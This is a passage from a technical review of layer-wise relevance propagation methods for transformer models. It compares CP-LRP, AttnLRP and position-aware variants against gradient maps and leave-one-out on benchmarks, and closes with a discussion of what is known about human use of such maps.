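To test CP-LRP, Ali and colleagues started from an empty input and added tokens in order of relevance, measuring how quickly the model's probability for the correct class rose. CP-LRP did best on all nine datasets. On SST-2, a collection of film reviews, it scored 0.908, compared with 0.847 for gradient×input and 0.664 for a random order. Most of the gain came from the LayerNorm repair, which scored 0.907 alone, compared with 0.855 for the attention repair alone.

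### Passing relevance through softmax

CP-LRP can show which tokens supplied information, but not why the model attended to them, because it assigns no relevance to the queries and keys. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) proposed rules that also propagate relevance through the attention weights.

AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product equally between its factors. In the example, the first token contributes 0.75 × 4 = 3, so its weight and its value receive 1.5 each. The second token's weight and value receive 1 each. The next rule passes the weights' relevance back through softmax to the scores:

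```
R(score_i) = score_i · ( R(weight_i) − weight_i · Σ_j R(weight_j) )
```

For the first token this gives 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2.5), or about −0.41. The second token's score is 0, so it receives no relevance. AttnLRP then divides the −0.41 equally between the query and the first key.

| Method | First value | Second value | First key | Query | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 3 | 2 | −0.82 | −0.82 | 3.35 |
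| CP-LRP | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | 1 | −0.21 | −0.21 | 2.09 |

The AttnLRP scores add up to 2.09, which is 2.91 short of 5. Achtibat and colleagues assign the missing 2.91 to a hidden bias, because softmax gives equal positive weights even when all its inputs are zero. They argue that distributing this amount among the inputs, as some earlier versions of LRP did, can make the relevance scores numerically unstable.

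They derive their rules from deep Taylor decomposition, using the actual input as the root point for softmax but zero for normalisation, because using the actual input there would again lose nearly all the relevance. The choice is sensible, but it illustrates Sixt and Landgraf's objection that the theory leaves the choice of root point too open to determine a single rule.

Achtibat and colleagues tested the methods by replacing tokens with a neutral value, once starting with the most relevant and once starting with the least relevant. The scores below measure the area between the two resulting curves of the model's output, so higher is better. The image model is the vision transformer ViT-B-16, and the language model is LLaMa 2-7b.

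| Method | ImageNet photographs | Film reviews | Next word, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | 0.25 | −2.22 |
| Gradient×input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| CP-LRP with LRP-ε | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP with LRP-γ | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP did best on all three, but on photographs nearly all of its lead over the original CP-LRP came from using LRP-γ in the linear layers. Passing relevance through softmax added only 0.13. On text, where AttnLRP used LRP-ε, the new attention rules may explain more of the improvement. But the two methods can also differ outside attention. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* notes that early LRP code for transformers had no rule for the activation functions between attention layers.

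AttnLRP also gives relevance scores to neurons inside the model. Achtibat and colleagues used these scores on Phi-1.5, a small language model, to find a neuron that helped complete "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". When they switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store.

### Adding the position of each token

Attention treats its input as an unordered set, so transformers need a separate signal for each token's position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues point out in *Revisiting LRP* (2025) that earlier versions of LRP gave this signal no relevance of its own.

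Some models add a position number to each number in the token's representation. The new rule divides relevance in proportion to the two parts. If the token contributes 3, the position contributes 1 and their sum has a relevance of 8, the token receives 6 and the position receives 2. Many newer models instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. In these models, the rule assigns half the relevance of each rotated query and key to the rotation. CP-LRP passes no relevance to the queries and keys, so Bakish and colleagues build on AttnLRP.

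Each token's score is the sum of the relevance of the token and of its position in every layer, excluding negative scores.

In a test like the one by Ali and colleagues, the new method raised LLaMa 2-7b's score on film reviews from 0.779 to 0.796. With the larger LLaMa 3-8B, the score rose from 0.365 to 0.377 on multiple-choice questions but only from 0.559 to 0.562 on predicting the next word. Relevance scores based on position alone did almost as well as AttnLRP, and slightly better on the multiple-choice questions. On photographs, removing the patches ranked least relevant disturbed the model less with the new method than with AttnLRP, but the new method did worse in three of six comparisons that removed the most relevant patches.

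The text says that the method reduced a measure of error by 51.41 percent for the Tiny-LLaMa model, but this figure belongs to the version that uses position alone. The full method reduced the error by 39 percent. The experiments compare the method only with AttnLRP, so they don't directly show how it compares with gradient maps.

### Checking the scores by leaving out one token

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared relevance with the change in the output when one token is missing. In the attention example, hiding the first token sends all the attention to the second and raises the output from 5 to 8, so the first token's leave-one-out score is 5 − 8 = −3. Hiding the second token lowers the output to 4, for a score of 1. CP-LRP gives the two tokens' values scores of 3 and 2, which don't show that the first token was holding the output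 down. AttnLRP captures a little of this effect through the negative score for the key.

On real text, however, CP-LRP was closer to leave-one-out. The table shows results for BERT, a 12-layer language model, on two collections of film reviews. The removal score is the difference between the results of removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant first.

| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, removal score | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, removal score |
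|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

You et al. blame the softmax rule, which relies on the slope at the current scores and so can miss the effect of removing a token entirely. Skipping that rule helped most in the middle and later layers.

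But leave-one-out isn't a perfect standard either. On IMDB, both versions of LRP had about twice the removal score of leave-one-out. When either of two words is enough for the prediction, leave-one-out gives both low scores, as with the fox's two ears. The results also conflict with the earlier test on LLaMa 2-7b, where AttnLRP clearly beat CP-LRP on IMDB. Which rule is better seems to depend on the model and the measure.

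Another weakness of AttnLRP, which no removal test would reveal, is that its scores can depend on the order of multiplication. Suppose a program multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24, and the relevance is split equally at each step. If the program multiplies 2 by 3 first, the three numbers receive relevance scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. You et al. found the same problem in a small attention network without softmax. Two orderings of the same multiplications gave AttnLRP scores that correlated at only 0.79, although the networks computed the same function. Integrated Gradients gave identical scores for both.

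### Gradient methods in 2026 comparisons

*Playing the Network Backward* compared LRP with gradient maps on a vision transformer, using 565 ImageNet photographs with exact object outlines. In the table, "output left" measures how much of the model's output remained as the top-ranked fifth of the pixels were removed. "Instability" is the largest change in the map after small changes to the photograph.

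| Method | Share of map on the object | Top pixel on the object | Output left (lower is better) | Instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.41 | 36.1% | 8.08 | 1.29 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.52 | 70.6% | 7.02 | 0.60 |
| LRP-γ | 0.64 | 87.3% | 6.64 | 0.30 |
| AttnLRP | 0.64 | 85.5% | 6.43 | 0.46 |
| New version of LRP-αβ | 0.71 | 82.5% | 7.48 | 0.73 |

Both established versions of LRP did better than both gradient methods on every measure. The paper's own version of LRP-αβ put the most relevance on the object but did worse than SmoothGrad on the removal test. So a map that follows the object more closely can be less accurate about what the model used.

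In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested gradient methods on the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Their own method, LTP, is closely related to LRP and borrows AttnLRP's treatment of softmax. They measured the probability of the correct next token when only the top-ranked tokens were kept, and subtracted the probability when those tokens were removed.

| Method | Factual sentences | Questions about a text | Film reviews |
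|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient×input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Average attention weights | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

The plain gradient was only slightly better than a random ranking on factual sentences and worse on the other two tasks. Even the model's average attention weights, which need no backward pass, beat Integrated Gradients. The comparison is evidence against gradient maps for this model, but only indirect evidence for LRP because it doesn't include AttnLRP or CP-LRP.

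### Using relevance to steer a model

Models that answer questions about images sometimes describe objects that aren't there. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) uses AttnLRP to reduce such errors while the model generates its answer. Their method, LIME, is unrelated to the older explanation method of the same name.

Before the model produces each token, the method computes how much relevance falls on the image and how much on the text. It then adjusts the keys and values in a few small steps to move relevance towards the image, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions too much. It discards the adjustments after each token, so the model never changes.

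With the model LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy on yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present rose from 79.8 to 87.9 percent, compared with 87.0 percent for the best rival method. The share of image descriptions that mentioned at least one object that wasn't in the image fell from 52 to 42.7 percent. The share of objects in the images that the descriptions mentioned also fell slightly, from 75.2 to 72 percent.

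The method was designed to increase the image's share of the relevance, which rose from 0.10 to 0.17. More surprisingly, the share of image relevance inside the box around the object in question also rose, from 0.27 to 0.35 after seven steps, although the method had no information about the object's location.

These results show that relevance can be useful without anyone looking at a map. They don't show that LRP is needed, because none of the rival methods in the benchmarks uses the same procedure with gradient×input in place of LRP. They all adjust the model in other ways. The method also slows the model, since every token requires several rounds of optimisation.

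### What is known about people

The evidence for these transformer methods comes from automated tests. Nobody in the experiments above used a map to predict a model's output, find a flaw or choose the better of two models, so the experiments can't show whether people would do better with AttnLRP than with a gradient map. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested LRP with people reading text, but their classifier was a convolutional network.

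Achtibat and colleagues come closest to a human standard in a test that uses questions whose answers are marked in a passage. They checked whether the token with the highest relevance lay inside the marked answer. With the language model Mixtral 8x7b, it did 96 percent of the time for AttnLRP, 68 percent for Integrated Gradients and 56 percent for gradient×input. A reader would probably find the AttnLRP maps more sensible. But the test assumes that the model relied only on the marked words, which the researchers acknowledge isn't entirely accurate.

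The position rules could also affect how well people do in a revealed-pixel task. In the examples from Bakish and colleagues, relevance based on position covers whole animals, while AttnLRP highlights separate patches. Whole shapes could make the animal easier to name.

A fair test on people would be easy to set up for CP-LRP, because the same code produces gradient×input maps when it stops treating those terms as constants. Language models add a difficulty that image classifiers don't have, because each token they write has its own map. A 200-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt produces at least 200,000 scores. Researchers would have to choose which to show, and in the Pac-Man study, choosing the right moments helped people more than the LRP maps did.
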